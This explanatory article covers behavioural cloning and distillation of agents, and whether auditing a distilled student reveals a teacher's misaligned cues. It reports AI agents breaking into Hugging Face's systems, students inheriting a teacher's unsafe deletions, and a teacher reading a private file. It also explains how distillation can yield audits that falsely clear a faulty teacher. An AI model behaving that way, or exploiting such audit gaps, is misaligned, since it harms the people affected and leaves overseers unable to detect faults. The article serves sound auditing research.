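# Does a student policy copy its teacher's misaligned cues? Behavioural cloning and the audit of distilled agents

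## Copying an agent from its actions, and why the copy gets audited

In machine learning, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot arm that picks up objects, or a language model that operates a web browser. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Behavioural cloning is a way to build a new agent by copying an existing one. A developer records what the existing agent, the teacher, observed and did, then trains a second model, the student, to give the same action for the same observation. The teacher may be another model or a person, and many papers call it the "expert", though it need not be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the method works with any teacher, good or bad. The student is therefore trained to copy the teacher's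 bad habits as well as its skills.

Distillation is the wider term for any training of a student on a teacher's outputs. Often the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to each available action. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) defines the technique this way for game-playing and similar agents. Probabilities carry more information than actions do. A teacher that moves up with probability 0.51 and one that moves up with probability 0.99 will often leave the same entry in a log. Behavioural cloning uses only the log, so people can use it if they can record a teacher but cannot look inside it.

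### The cloning loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the student is doing, called a loss. For behavioural cloning the simplest loss is the share of recorded observations on which the student picks a different action from the teacher. With N recorded pairs, each an observation xᵢ and the teacher's action aᵢ, and a student policy π:

L(π) = (number of pairs with π(xᵢ) ≠ aᵢ) / N

Take five invented moments from Pong, the old video game in which two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball.

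| Ball, relative to the player's paddle | Teacher's move | Student's probability for that move | Student's likelier move | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far above | up | 0.90 | up | 0.11 |
| far below | down | 0.95 | down | 0.05 |
| slightly above | up | 0.80 | up | 0.22 |
| slightly below | down | 0.60 | down | 0.51 |
| level, rising | up | 0.30 | down | 1.20 |

The student disagrees with the teacher on one move in five, so the loss is 0.2. In practice, developers mostly use the log loss in the last column, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's move. It averages 0.42 here, and the one wrong move accounts for more than half of the total. Training adjusts the student to lower this average. Both losses compare only the student's moves with the teacher's, not the reasons behind them.

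The comparison is looser still for language-model agents, because the recorded "action" is a piece of writing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trains web agents whose responses have five parts. The first four are for reasoning, planning and notes, and only the last goes to the browser as a command. When a teacher rewrote a student's failed steps, the words of the corrected command accounted for only a few per cent of the loss. Most of the rest measured how unfamiliar the teacher's wording was to the student.

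The student's model class, the set of policies it can represent, limits how low the loss can go. The teacher is realisable if its policy is in that set, and otherwise the class is misspecified. For example, a Pong student whose input leaves out the ball can never exactly represent a teacher that follows the ball, and training will push it towards using whatever else in its input predicts the ball's position.

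### Held-out error and closed-loop behaviour

Developers usually test a clone on recorded episodes of the teacher that they kept out of training. The held-out error is how often the student's action differs from the teacher's on those recordings. For robots, whose actions are continuous movements, it is the average distance between the two actions. A low held-out error does not guarantee good closed-loop behaviour after deployment, when each of the student's actions affects what it observes next, because the recordings contain only states reached while the teacher was choosing the actions.

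One reason is drift. A small mistake can take the student into a situation the teacher would not have reached. The student has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured this in software-repair agents cloned from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025). They found that the student's situations moved further from the teacher's as an episode went on. Theorists have bounded how much such errors can worsen the student's performance over an episode, based on its number of steps, or horizon.

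Recordings also leave out some situations. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on human demonstrations of one task, picking up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and dropping it in a basket. Cowling then compared the policies' held-out errors with their results in 930 runs on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position. The human demonstrators had always started the task, so no held-out recording could contain this failure, and the idle moments at the start of the recordings lowered the error of a policy that kept still. When Cowling cut those moments out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70.

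That upside-down ranking may partly come from the scoring, since Cowling scored some policies over 24 future steps and others over as many as 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal held-out errors with the most training data (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of that difference lay in whether the arm started. This result comes from one task on one arm. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that lower error generally went with higher success across a larger set of policies on the RoboCasa robot benchmark, though giving the policy a longer history lowered both error and success. Held-out error is therefore informative on average but a poor guide for comparing any two particular policies.

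Robustness tests on recorded states have the same weakness. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), researchers fed robot policies slightly wrong position readings and measured how far the actions followed the error. The policy that looked most robust on recorded states was the most fragile when it ran in closed loop.

### How a capable agent comes to hold a misaligned cue

A cue is a feature of the observation that, when changed alone, changes what a policy does. The direct way to find out whether a policy relies on a feature is an intervention, which means setting that feature by hand and watching the response. A misaligned cue is one that tracks the intended goal throughout training but stops tracking it elsewhere. An agent can rely on a misaligned cue and still be very good at its task.

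The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Training had never distinguished getting the coin from going right, so an agent that had learned to go right still collected full reward.

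Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for this to happen. Training has to be varied enough to produce real skill, and some proxy has to correlate with the goal during training but not afterwards. They think both conditions are common, and that whether the agent learns the goal or the proxy depends mostly on which is easier to learn. In this case, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the goal that the agent learned. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

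Scores can hide such a cue even when the test conditions are right. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Most of those coins seem to have been on the agents' way.

### Why auditors study the student

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, describe distillation as a common way to get a smaller, cheaper agent for deployment. The student's developer may know little about the teacher. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that checks before deployment matter most when the teacher is external, proprietary or trained under unknown incentives.

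In other cases the auditor is interested in the teacher but cannot get enough access to it. Outsiders can often only send inputs to the most advanced systems and read the outputs, and even that access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Access has stayed limited even after serious incidents. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that they could not query the main model involved. Cost is another obstacle. Ishmam and Marino distil web agents because the large closed models are slow and expensive to run, which is also a problem for an auditor who wants thousands of test episodes.

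A teacher may also be fully available but unreadable, as a large neural network usually is. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns trained networks into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) notes that such models are readable only while they stay small.

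Auditing a model through a readable student predates the current agents. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) examined scoring models that the researchers could not query, using only tables of cases and their scores. One table came from the Chicago Police Department, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. It held 16 features, of which the police said the score used eight. The student gave weight to only those eight, although the others, including race and sex, did help to predict who was actually involved in shootings. This result is encouraging, but it has two limits. A student cannot reveal a feature that is missing from the data, and the researchers' own statistical test indicated that the public data on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, probably lacked at least one feature that the score used. Risk scores also judge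 cases one at a time, so the student's outputs did not affect the cases it saw next, as an agent's actions can.

These motives lead to two questions: whether the student is safe, and whether it is good evidence about the teacher. An auditor can work on the first without seeing the teacher, by testing the student in the conditions where it will run. A student can be safe without being good evidence about its teacher, so the second question requires either a comparison with the teacher or an argument that this kind of training would have carried the teacher's cues across.

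### What copying can do to a cue

There are four possibilities for any one cue. The last column assumes that the cue is misaligned, that it is the only cue at issue, and that the audit reliably detects it.

| Teacher relies on it | Student relies on it | Fate of the cue | Student's audit, taken as a verdict on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inherited | correct: both fail |
| yes | no | dropped | false clearance |
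| no | yes | added | false alarm |
| no | no | absent from both | correct: both pass |

A false clearance occurs when the student passes an audit its teacher would fail, and a false alarm occurs when the student fails an audit its teacher would pass. For someone deciding whether to trust a closed teacher, a false clearance is the more serious error because it leaves a dangerous system in use with a clean report. A false alarm wastes effort and may condemn a sound system. If the student is what will be deployed, however, the alarm is correct, because the student has the fault wherever it came from.

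A student can inherit a behaviour that inspecting its training data would not predict. Dang and colleagues found that students of a teacher prone to deleting things became more prone to it themselves, although the researchers had filtered every destructive action out of the training data. Something close to a false clearance has occurred in copyright disputes over image generators. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) concerns tests for whether a model was trained on a given image. The tests succeed on the teacher but perform near chance on its distilled student, so a rights holder with access only to the student gets a result that seems to clear the provider.

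A close match between the two models' actions does not show which row of the table applies. Models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features, a pattern known as the Rashomon effect, which Vidal and Ferry discuss. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among language models, which often gave the same answer for different reasons.

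Suppose that a Pong player follows one of two rules. Under the ball rule, it moves its paddle towards the height of the ball. Under the paddle rule, it ignores the ball and moves towards the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent is a simple program that chases the ball with a slight delay, so its paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height, and the two rules produce the same move in 98% of recorded states. They conflict in the other 2%, for instance just after a bounce, when the ball has changed direction and the opponent has not yet caught up. The 98% figure is invented, but Delfosse and colleagues found that the two heights correlate above 99% in the actual game and that trained agents' performance collapses when the opponent is hidden. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that an agent might be following the opponent's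 paddle.

The intended goal is to return the ball, so the opponent's paddle is the misaligned cue. The audit hides the opponent while the player continues, which doesn't affect a player using the ball rule but leaves one using the paddle rule with nothing to follow. Suppose a student is trained on recorded games from a teacher that uses one of these rules. If the teacher uses the paddle rule but the student learns the ball rule, the student passes and the auditor clears a faulty teacher. If the teacher uses the ball rule but the student learns the paddle rule, the auditor blames a sound teacher for a fault that arose in the copying. In either case, the teacher and student make the same move on 98% of the recorded states.

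## What the error bounds promise about a student

Held-out error measures mistakes one step at a time, but an auditor wants to know about whole episodes, for instance whether a web agent ever deletes a file it should have left alone. Theorists have proved inequalities, called error bounds, that connect the two for every environment and teacher meeting certain conditions. The classical bound is so loose that it often rules nothing out. A newer one is much tighter, but distilled agents often don't meet its conditions.

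### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it. Suppose that an episode has T steps and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so a whole episode costs at most T. Write J for a policy's expected total cost per episode, and let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which the student picks a different action. Held-out error is an estimate of this ε. The bound is:

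J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The proof is based on the student's first mistake. Until then, the student has made the same moves as the teacher, so it is in a state the teacher would also have reached. Its chance of making the first mistake at a given step is therefore no greater than its error on the teacher's states at that step. Adding these chances over T steps gives a probability of at most Tε that the student makes any mistake. After a mistake, the student may be in a state that no recording contains, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum penalty of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound of T²ε.

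For a student with ε = 0.01 and episodes of T = 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the most an episode can cost. The bound therefore doesn't rule out complete failure, even though the student matches 99% of the teacher's recorded actions.

Ross and colleagues point out that a student really does this badly on some tasks, so better mathematics would not remove the problem. An error of 1% over 100 steps amounts to one wrong action per episode, and that action may always be the first. A student that never recovers from it can have a held-out error of just 1% and still incur the maximum loss in every episode. Cowling's robot policy, which had the lowest held-out error and hardly ever left its rest position, was close to this case.

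If the mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, the same argument gives 50.5 instead of 100, because a late mistake leaves fewer steps to affect. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a student that predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training the student sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. With ε = 0.01 and 100 items, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one for a student that always sees the correct previous item.

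The theorem allows any cost between 0 and 1, so an auditor can count misconduct by assigning 1 to each step at which the agent does something forbidden and 0 to every other step. The bound then limits how much more misconduct the student can show than the teacher, which bears on whether the student is safe. Counting the steps without misconduct instead limits how much less the student can show, which an auditor needs to know when studying the student in order to judge the teacher. At ε = 0.01 and T = 100, neither limit rules anything out. Lowering both to a single step would require the student to differ from the teacher on no more than one recorded action in 10,000.

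### The linear bound

Ross and colleagues get a far smaller number by measuring ε on the states that the student itself reaches. They also introduce a quantity u, the most that one departure from the teacher's choice can add to the cost of the episode if the teacher takes over at the next step. The bound becomes:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

Here the proof uses a series of episodes in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest. The teacher controls the whole episode when t = 0, and the student does when t = T. Raising t by one replaces one of the teacher's actions with the student's, in a state that the student reached by itself. The two actions differ with a probability equal to the student's error at that step, and a difference adds at most u to the cost. Summing over all T replacements gives uTε. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is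 at most 1.

The improvement from 100 to 1 depends on u being small. The value of u is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the teacher, and it is small for other costs if the teacher can recover from a slip within a few steps. But if one slip can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears. When the auditor asks how much misconduct the student might fail to show, u must also cover departures that prevent misconduct. If the teacher's misconduct takes several steps to set up, a student that misses one step may never show it.

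The improvement also requires the developer to measure ε on the student's own states. This means asking the teacher what it would have done there, as in DAgger, the training procedure that Ross and colleagues propose. An error measured on held-out recordings belongs only in the quadratic bound. Papers sometimes blur the distinction between these two kinds of error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) credits the quadratic bound to Ross and colleagues but prints it with ε measured on the student's states. That version is true, since u never exceeds T, but it is a different theorem. An auditor who confuses the two errors could report a limit of 1 when the recordings support only a limit of 100.

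Spencer and colleagues suspect that an intermediate case is common in practice, in which the student reaches no state more than C times as often as the teacher does. The extra cost is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller, and ε can be measured from recordings. With C = 5 and the other values as before, the limit is 5. But C is hard to know in advance, and it is infinite if the student reaches any state that the teacher never visits.

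### The log-loss bound

Foster and colleagues showed that counting errors step by step accounted for much of the gap that older results had found between cloning from recordings and training with a teacher that can be queried. That gap had made cloning look inherently worse. They studied students trained with the log loss and assumed that the teacher is realisable.

Their argument starts from the probability of a whole episode. This is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability for its action and the environment's probability for the next state. Only the policy's factors differ between one student and another. Adding up the log loss over an episode therefore gives, apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of the entire episode. The student with the lowest total log loss is the one that makes the recorded episodes most probable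 as wholes. Standard statistical theory covers estimates of this kind, and with probability at least 1 − δ it gives:

D²(student, teacher) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, |Π| is the number of policies in the student's model class, and the logarithm is natural. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the episode's probabilities under the student and the teacher. It is 0 if each episode has the same probability under both policies and 2 if the policies have no episode in common. The horizon T does not appear in the bound, although a longer task may need a larger class of policies.

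When the teacher is deterministic, we can avoid the quadratic bound by measuring the share of episodes that contain any disagreement. This share is the same whether the student or the teacher chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. An error measured on the teacher's episodes therefore applies to the student's episodes without an extra factor of T. The lost reward is then at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode.

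Like cloning itself, the bound applies to any teacher, good or bad. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates it for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole episode. The student's average score falls short of the teacher's by at most D, the square root of D². The score could be 1 if the agent deletes a file without permission and 0 otherwise, so the bound covers bad conduct as well as skill. With enough recordings, the student must misbehave almost as often as its teacher. Of the theoretical results, this one best supports auditing a teacher through its student.

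"Enough" can be a large number, however. Take a class of |Π| = 10⁶ policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000 recorded episodes. The logarithm of 20 million is 16.8, so the bound is about 0.034. Now suppose that the teacher misbehaves in a share p of its episodes and the student never does. The smallest squared distance consistent with this is 2 − 2√(1 − p), which reaches 0.034 when p is about 0.033. Misconduct in about 3% of the teacher's episodes could therefore vanish from the student without violating the bound. The same calculation gives the range of student behaviour for other rates of misconduct:

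| Teacher's episodes with the misconduct | Smallest share the bound allows in the student | Largest share the bound allows in the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 23.4% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 68.0% |

These figures depend on how the distance is defined. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a factor of ½, so its squared distance runs from 0 to 1. Someone who mistakenly read 0.034 on that scale would conclude that misconduct in 6.6% of episodes could vanish, which is twice the correct figure.

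The bound is a worst case, and exact training would do somewhat better. If the recordings contain misconduct, a student that gives it zero probability has infinite log loss, so training would not produce that student. But developers often run a model by always taking its most likely action. If the teacher misbehaves at random on 3% of its visits to some state, a student that has learned this rate perfectly will never misbehave there when run this way. The bound applies to a student that samples its actions from its learned probabilities, so an auditor should also run the student by sampling.

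Rarer misconduct requires more recordings. If the teacher does something in one episode in 1,000, it takes about 34,000 recordings, with the same class and δ, for the bound to rule out a student that never does it. A class of a million policies is also tiny. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings. On that count, the bound stays at or above 2, where it excludes nothing, until there are about 22 million recordings. Foster and colleagues use finer measures of complexity for some classes, such as the number of parameters in a linear policy, but they leave open which measure is right for policy classes in general. For a large network, then, the bound describes how the error shrinks as recordings accumulate, but it does not give a figure for an audit report.

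Their experiments support the claim about horizon. They cloned agents for Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and the Atari game BeamRider. The student network had the same design as the teacher's, so the teacher was realisable. As episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, the student's shortfall in reward stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The shortfall grew with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, but there longer strings also required a more complex teacher. In one Walker2d training run, held-out log loss tracked the student's reward closely, while the squared distance between actions tracked it less well. This is some reason to prefer log loss as a held-out measure when the student outputs probabilities.

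### Students that cannot represent their teacher

Developers often distil a large model into a small one, so distilled agents are likely to break the realisability condition. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens then. Suppose the best student in the class is at a squared distance b from the teacher. However many recordings there are, training with the log loss can return a worse student, whose squared distance over T steps is of the order of bT, up to a constant ceiling. If b is 0.0001, that distance could be around 0.01 over 100 steps and 0.1 over 1,000.

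Changing the loss does not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses gives a squared distance larger than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon T. Another method avoids this growth but is computationally impractical for ordinary models. However, if the policy class nearly contains the teacher, under a stricter measure of distance than Hellinger's, the log-loss student's error does not depend on T.

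Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for the effect in simulated walking and running tasks. Their teachers used the simulator's full state, which the students could not see. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not automatically mean larger losses. The cloned students fell further behind their teachers as the horizon grew. The gap also grew for students trained with DAgger, but less strongly.

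This contrasts with the flat results of Foster and colleagues in similar tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification is the more fundamental source of horizon dependence. Their explanation fits the theory but rests on comparing two separate sets of experiments. Song and colleagues trained on squared distances between actions and used different tasks and teachers, so misspecification was not the only difference. A cleaner test would shrink the student in steps and keep everything else fixed.

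An auditor cannot make up for a student that is too small by collecting more recordings. In the realisable case, the absence of a behaviour from the student becomes stronger evidence that the teacher lacks it too as n grows. In the misspecified case this inference no longer holds, since the student's class may be unable to represent the behaviour.

### Continuous actions

The log-loss bound also assumes that a student can reproduce the teacher's actions exactly. A language-model agent can, because it picks each token from a finite list, but a robot's motor command is a real number. If the teacher always sends 0.7300 and the student always sends 0.7301, their actions never coincide, so the squared Hellinger distance is at its maximum of 2 even though the copy is nearly perfect. For robots, theorists therefore measure the distance between commands, and small differences can grow over time.

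Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a student's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the teacher is smooth and deterministic, the physics is smooth, and the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast with or without the teacher in control. The theorem covers smooth students that react only to the current state and whose randomness, if they have any, is the same in every state. For some tasks of this kind, the student's closed-loop error is exponentially larger than the error achievable on the teacher's states. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write the growth factor as Cᵀ, where T is the horizon and C is above 1. If C were 1.1, to take an invented value, a hundred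 steps would multiply a small error by almost 14,000, unless it reached a ceiling first.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own physics and its own teacher. The student has too few recordings to tell which world it is in. Each teacher's corrections keep its own world steady but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both worlds but would copy either teacher poorly. A student that matches the recordings destabilises one of the worlds, and there its small errors grow exponentially. The argument concerns the form of the student, so it applies to every training method that uses recordings alone.

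Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be hard in this way. The ordinary clone's errors compounded. Sending random commands, or none, gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every trained student. Students that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than the ordinary clone. This technique, called action chunking, falls outside the theorem because the student no longer reacts to every state.

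Zhang and colleagues proved that predicting actions in long enough chunks prevents error from growing exponentially whenever the system is stable without a controller. For systems that are unstable on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that no method can prevent this growth using only ordinary recordings. For those systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's commands while recording, so that the recordings include small deviations and the teacher's corrections. This requires new recordings, so an auditor who has only old logs cannot do it.

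Many robot models instead divide each continuous command into bins and predict the bin, which makes the action discrete again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that the error from binning grows only polynomially with the horizon if the physics is stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually from state to state. Training on more recordings does not remove the binning error.

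These theorems concern worst cases, and many cloned robots work well. But they show that a cloned robot can fail in closed loop because of an instability its teacher does not have. An auditor should therefore check whether the student also crashes in an unchanged environment before treating a crash as evidence of the teacher's misaligned cue.

### Teachers whose faults count as noise

Sriraman and colleagues (June 2026) reach a discouraging result for cloning, but their aim differs from an auditor's. They assume that the recordings come from a noisy version of a clean teacher worth copying. At every step, the noisy teacher follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η and a corrupting policy with probability η. The researchers ask how many recordings a student needs to perform as well as the clean teacher.

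With recordings alone, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the horizon T once the rate of corrupt steps, η, exceeds roughly 1/T. For example, if 5% of steps are corrupt, an episode of 100 steps is free of corruption with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the student can instead choose its own actions and query the noisy teacher in each state it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues' interactive method clearly outperformed cloning when the teacher was very noisy and roughly matched it when the noise was low.

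An auditor wants a student that copies the teacher as it is, including its faults. Ordinary cloning suits this purpose because the log-loss bound still applies to the noisy teacher if the student's class can represent it. Sriraman and colleagues treat it as an obstacle that training on noisy recordings can guarantee closeness only to the noisy teacher, but an auditor needs that guarantee.

The methods that overcome the obstacle would, by contrast, make a student worse evidence about its teacher, because they aim to remove some of the teacher's faults. When the clean teacher is deterministic and the noise is unknown and not too strong, these methods in effect train the student to do what the teacher does most of the time in each state. A successful student would drop misconduct that occurs at random on 5% of visits to a state, because it counts as noise, but would keep misconduct that a cue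 triggers every time, because it counts as part of the clean policy. An auditor should therefore find out whether the developer trained the student to match the teacher or to improve on it.

### When interaction with the teacher helps

The linear bound suggests that letting the student query its teacher during training reduces the error that builds up over a long horizon. Foster and colleagues found that this benefit mostly disappears if the teacher is realisable and the student uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical students do. Under those conditions, no single interactive method outperforms log-loss cloning for every policy class. For misspecified students, *Feedback in Imitation Learning* and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) both present some form of interaction as the way to avoid error that grows quadratically with the horizon.

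In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues identified another benefit of interaction, which is that it reduces what the student must be able to represent. A cloned student must represent the teacher's policy, while their interactive method, OVI, needs only a model class that contains the teacher's value function. This function gives the expected total reward from taking a given action and then following the teacher. It can be much simpler than the policy, for instance when the teacher chooses in a complicated way between equally good actions.

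Interaction is provably necessary for this saving. Without further assumptions, the amount of data needed by any method that uses only recordings grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's policy class. In the experiments, the teacher's network had a width of 64, and OVI's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the student's network was much smaller.

Viano and colleagues point out that students of this kind match the teacher's reward without matching the states it visits. This makes the method good for building a small agent but poor for building an audit target. Suppose a teacher reads a private file while completing a task, and doing so does not affect its reward. A student trained to match the reward could leave that step out, perform the task just as well, and pass an audit that the teacher would fail.

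Foster and colleagues give a similar case with two steps. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can repair any mistake in the first. An interactive student learns the repair but not the pattern, and still gets the same reward as the teacher. The linear bound holds for this student when the cost function is the task's own. If the cost function counts the teacher's first action as misconduct, the error at that step stays large, and so does the bound.

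Interaction can also help identify the teacher, if the learner queries it about more than the states that matter for the task. In another construction by Foster and colleagues, two candidate teachers behave differently only in one special state that neither ever visits, so no recording contains it, and DAgger does not reach it either. A method that deliberately visits that state and queries the teacher there can tell the two apart in a few episodes.

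### The environment behind every bound

All of these bounds compare the student and teacher in a single environment, the one in which the teacher was recorded. In the quadratic bound, ε is an average over the states that the teacher reaches there. In the log-loss bound, the probability of every episode depends partly on the environment's probabilities. An audit often changes the environment, for example by hiding an object or moving a goal, because a misaligned cue may be detectable only then.

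The ratio C that Spencer and colleagues use roughly indicates how much such a change weakens a guarantee. In the Pong example, the ball rule and the paddle rule conflict in 2% of recorded states. An audit of only those states makes them 50 times as common as they were in the recordings. A student with a held-out error of 1% might make all its errors there and so disagree with its teacher in half of the audit's states. If the audit instead hides the opponent, it creates states that never occur in the recordings. C is then infinite, and no held-out error, however small, limits the disagreement.

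In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right can produce exactly the same episodes. When they do, more recordings from the same levels cannot distinguish them. The squared Hellinger distance between their episode distributions is then 0, the best value that any bound could guarantee, but the distance can be as high as 2 once the auditor moves the coin.

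## What recorded actions can reveal about the teacher's cues

A student trained on recordings from CoinRun's training levels could learn either to seek the coin or to run right, because the cloning loss compares only moves. If two policies, π₁ and π₂, choose the same move in every recorded state, every term of the loss is the same for both, so L(π₁) = L(π₂), however differently they would act elsewhere. Their log losses are also equal if each recorded move has the same probability under both policies.

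More recordings of the same kind don't help. By Bayes' rule, each recorded move a in a state x multiplies an auditor's odds that the teacher follows π₁ rather than π₂ by π₁(a|x) / π₂(a|x), the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the move. If every ratio is 1, the odds don't change. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proved a result of this form for rival models of an environment and checked the proof by computer. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner's records include late deliveries on the route but never a shipment sent just after one, so they cannot show whether lateness persists. Similarly, Pong recordings could contain every height of the ball and every height of the opponent's paddle but no state in which the two are far apart.

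The same reasoning applies to the student's audit. If a teacher using the ball rule and a teacher using the paddle rule would produce the same recordings, then training on them in the same way gives the same range of students. The student is equally likely to pass whichever teacher it was copied from, so a pass should not change the auditor's opinion of the teacher. The one exception is that the student's result may show which rule is easier to learn, which hints at the teacher's rule if the two were trained in similar ways.

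Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, cloned 100 policies from one dataset, changing only the random seed. Each policy controlled a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then computed every episode each policy could produce, with its probability, and found that 82 of the 100 behaved identically. But these 82 did not all respond most strongly to the same inputs. Fuel, for example, was the second most important input for some and the third for others.

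When the researchers tested five of these policies on seven jobs instead of five, one finished in every episode, one in 94% of episodes, one in 18%, and two in none. The importance rankings were based on the network's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs, which is weaker evidence of a cue than an intervention. Some of the failures may also have occurred simply because the training data never included those job counts. Even so, the recordings did not determine what the students would do in a slightly longer task.

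### What settles the choice

When several cues fit the recorded actions equally well, the student's design determines which one it learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists four influences on which solution a network finds: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. The student's inputs also matter, since it can't use a feature it doesn't receive.

Networks tend to rely on the simplest feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Accuracy stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to roughly chance when the simplest one was. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks relied more on colour than on orientation, and suggests that this is because many more parameter settings produce a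 simple rule than a complex one.

Langosco and colleagues saw a similar preference in an agent trained by reward. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape.

If the student has the same architecture and inputs as its teacher, the same preference for simple cues may lead both to the same cue. Their shared design would then explain the match, but the auditor would need evidence that they share the preference. Even with the same design, the teacher may have trained on rewards in varied conditions that ruled out the simple cue, while the student saw only recordings in which that cue always worked.

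### How many states it takes to see a conflict

In the Pong example, the ball rule and the paddle rule agree in 98% of states. If a developer records n states independently, the chance that none contains a conflict is 0.98ⁿ. But successive frames are not independent. After a bounce, the opponent may take ten frames to catch up with the ball, and all ten show the same conflict. The last column of the table assumes that frames come in blocks of ten, and that either every frame in a block contains a conflict or none does.

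| Recorded states | Chance of no conflict, independent states | Chance of no conflict, blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

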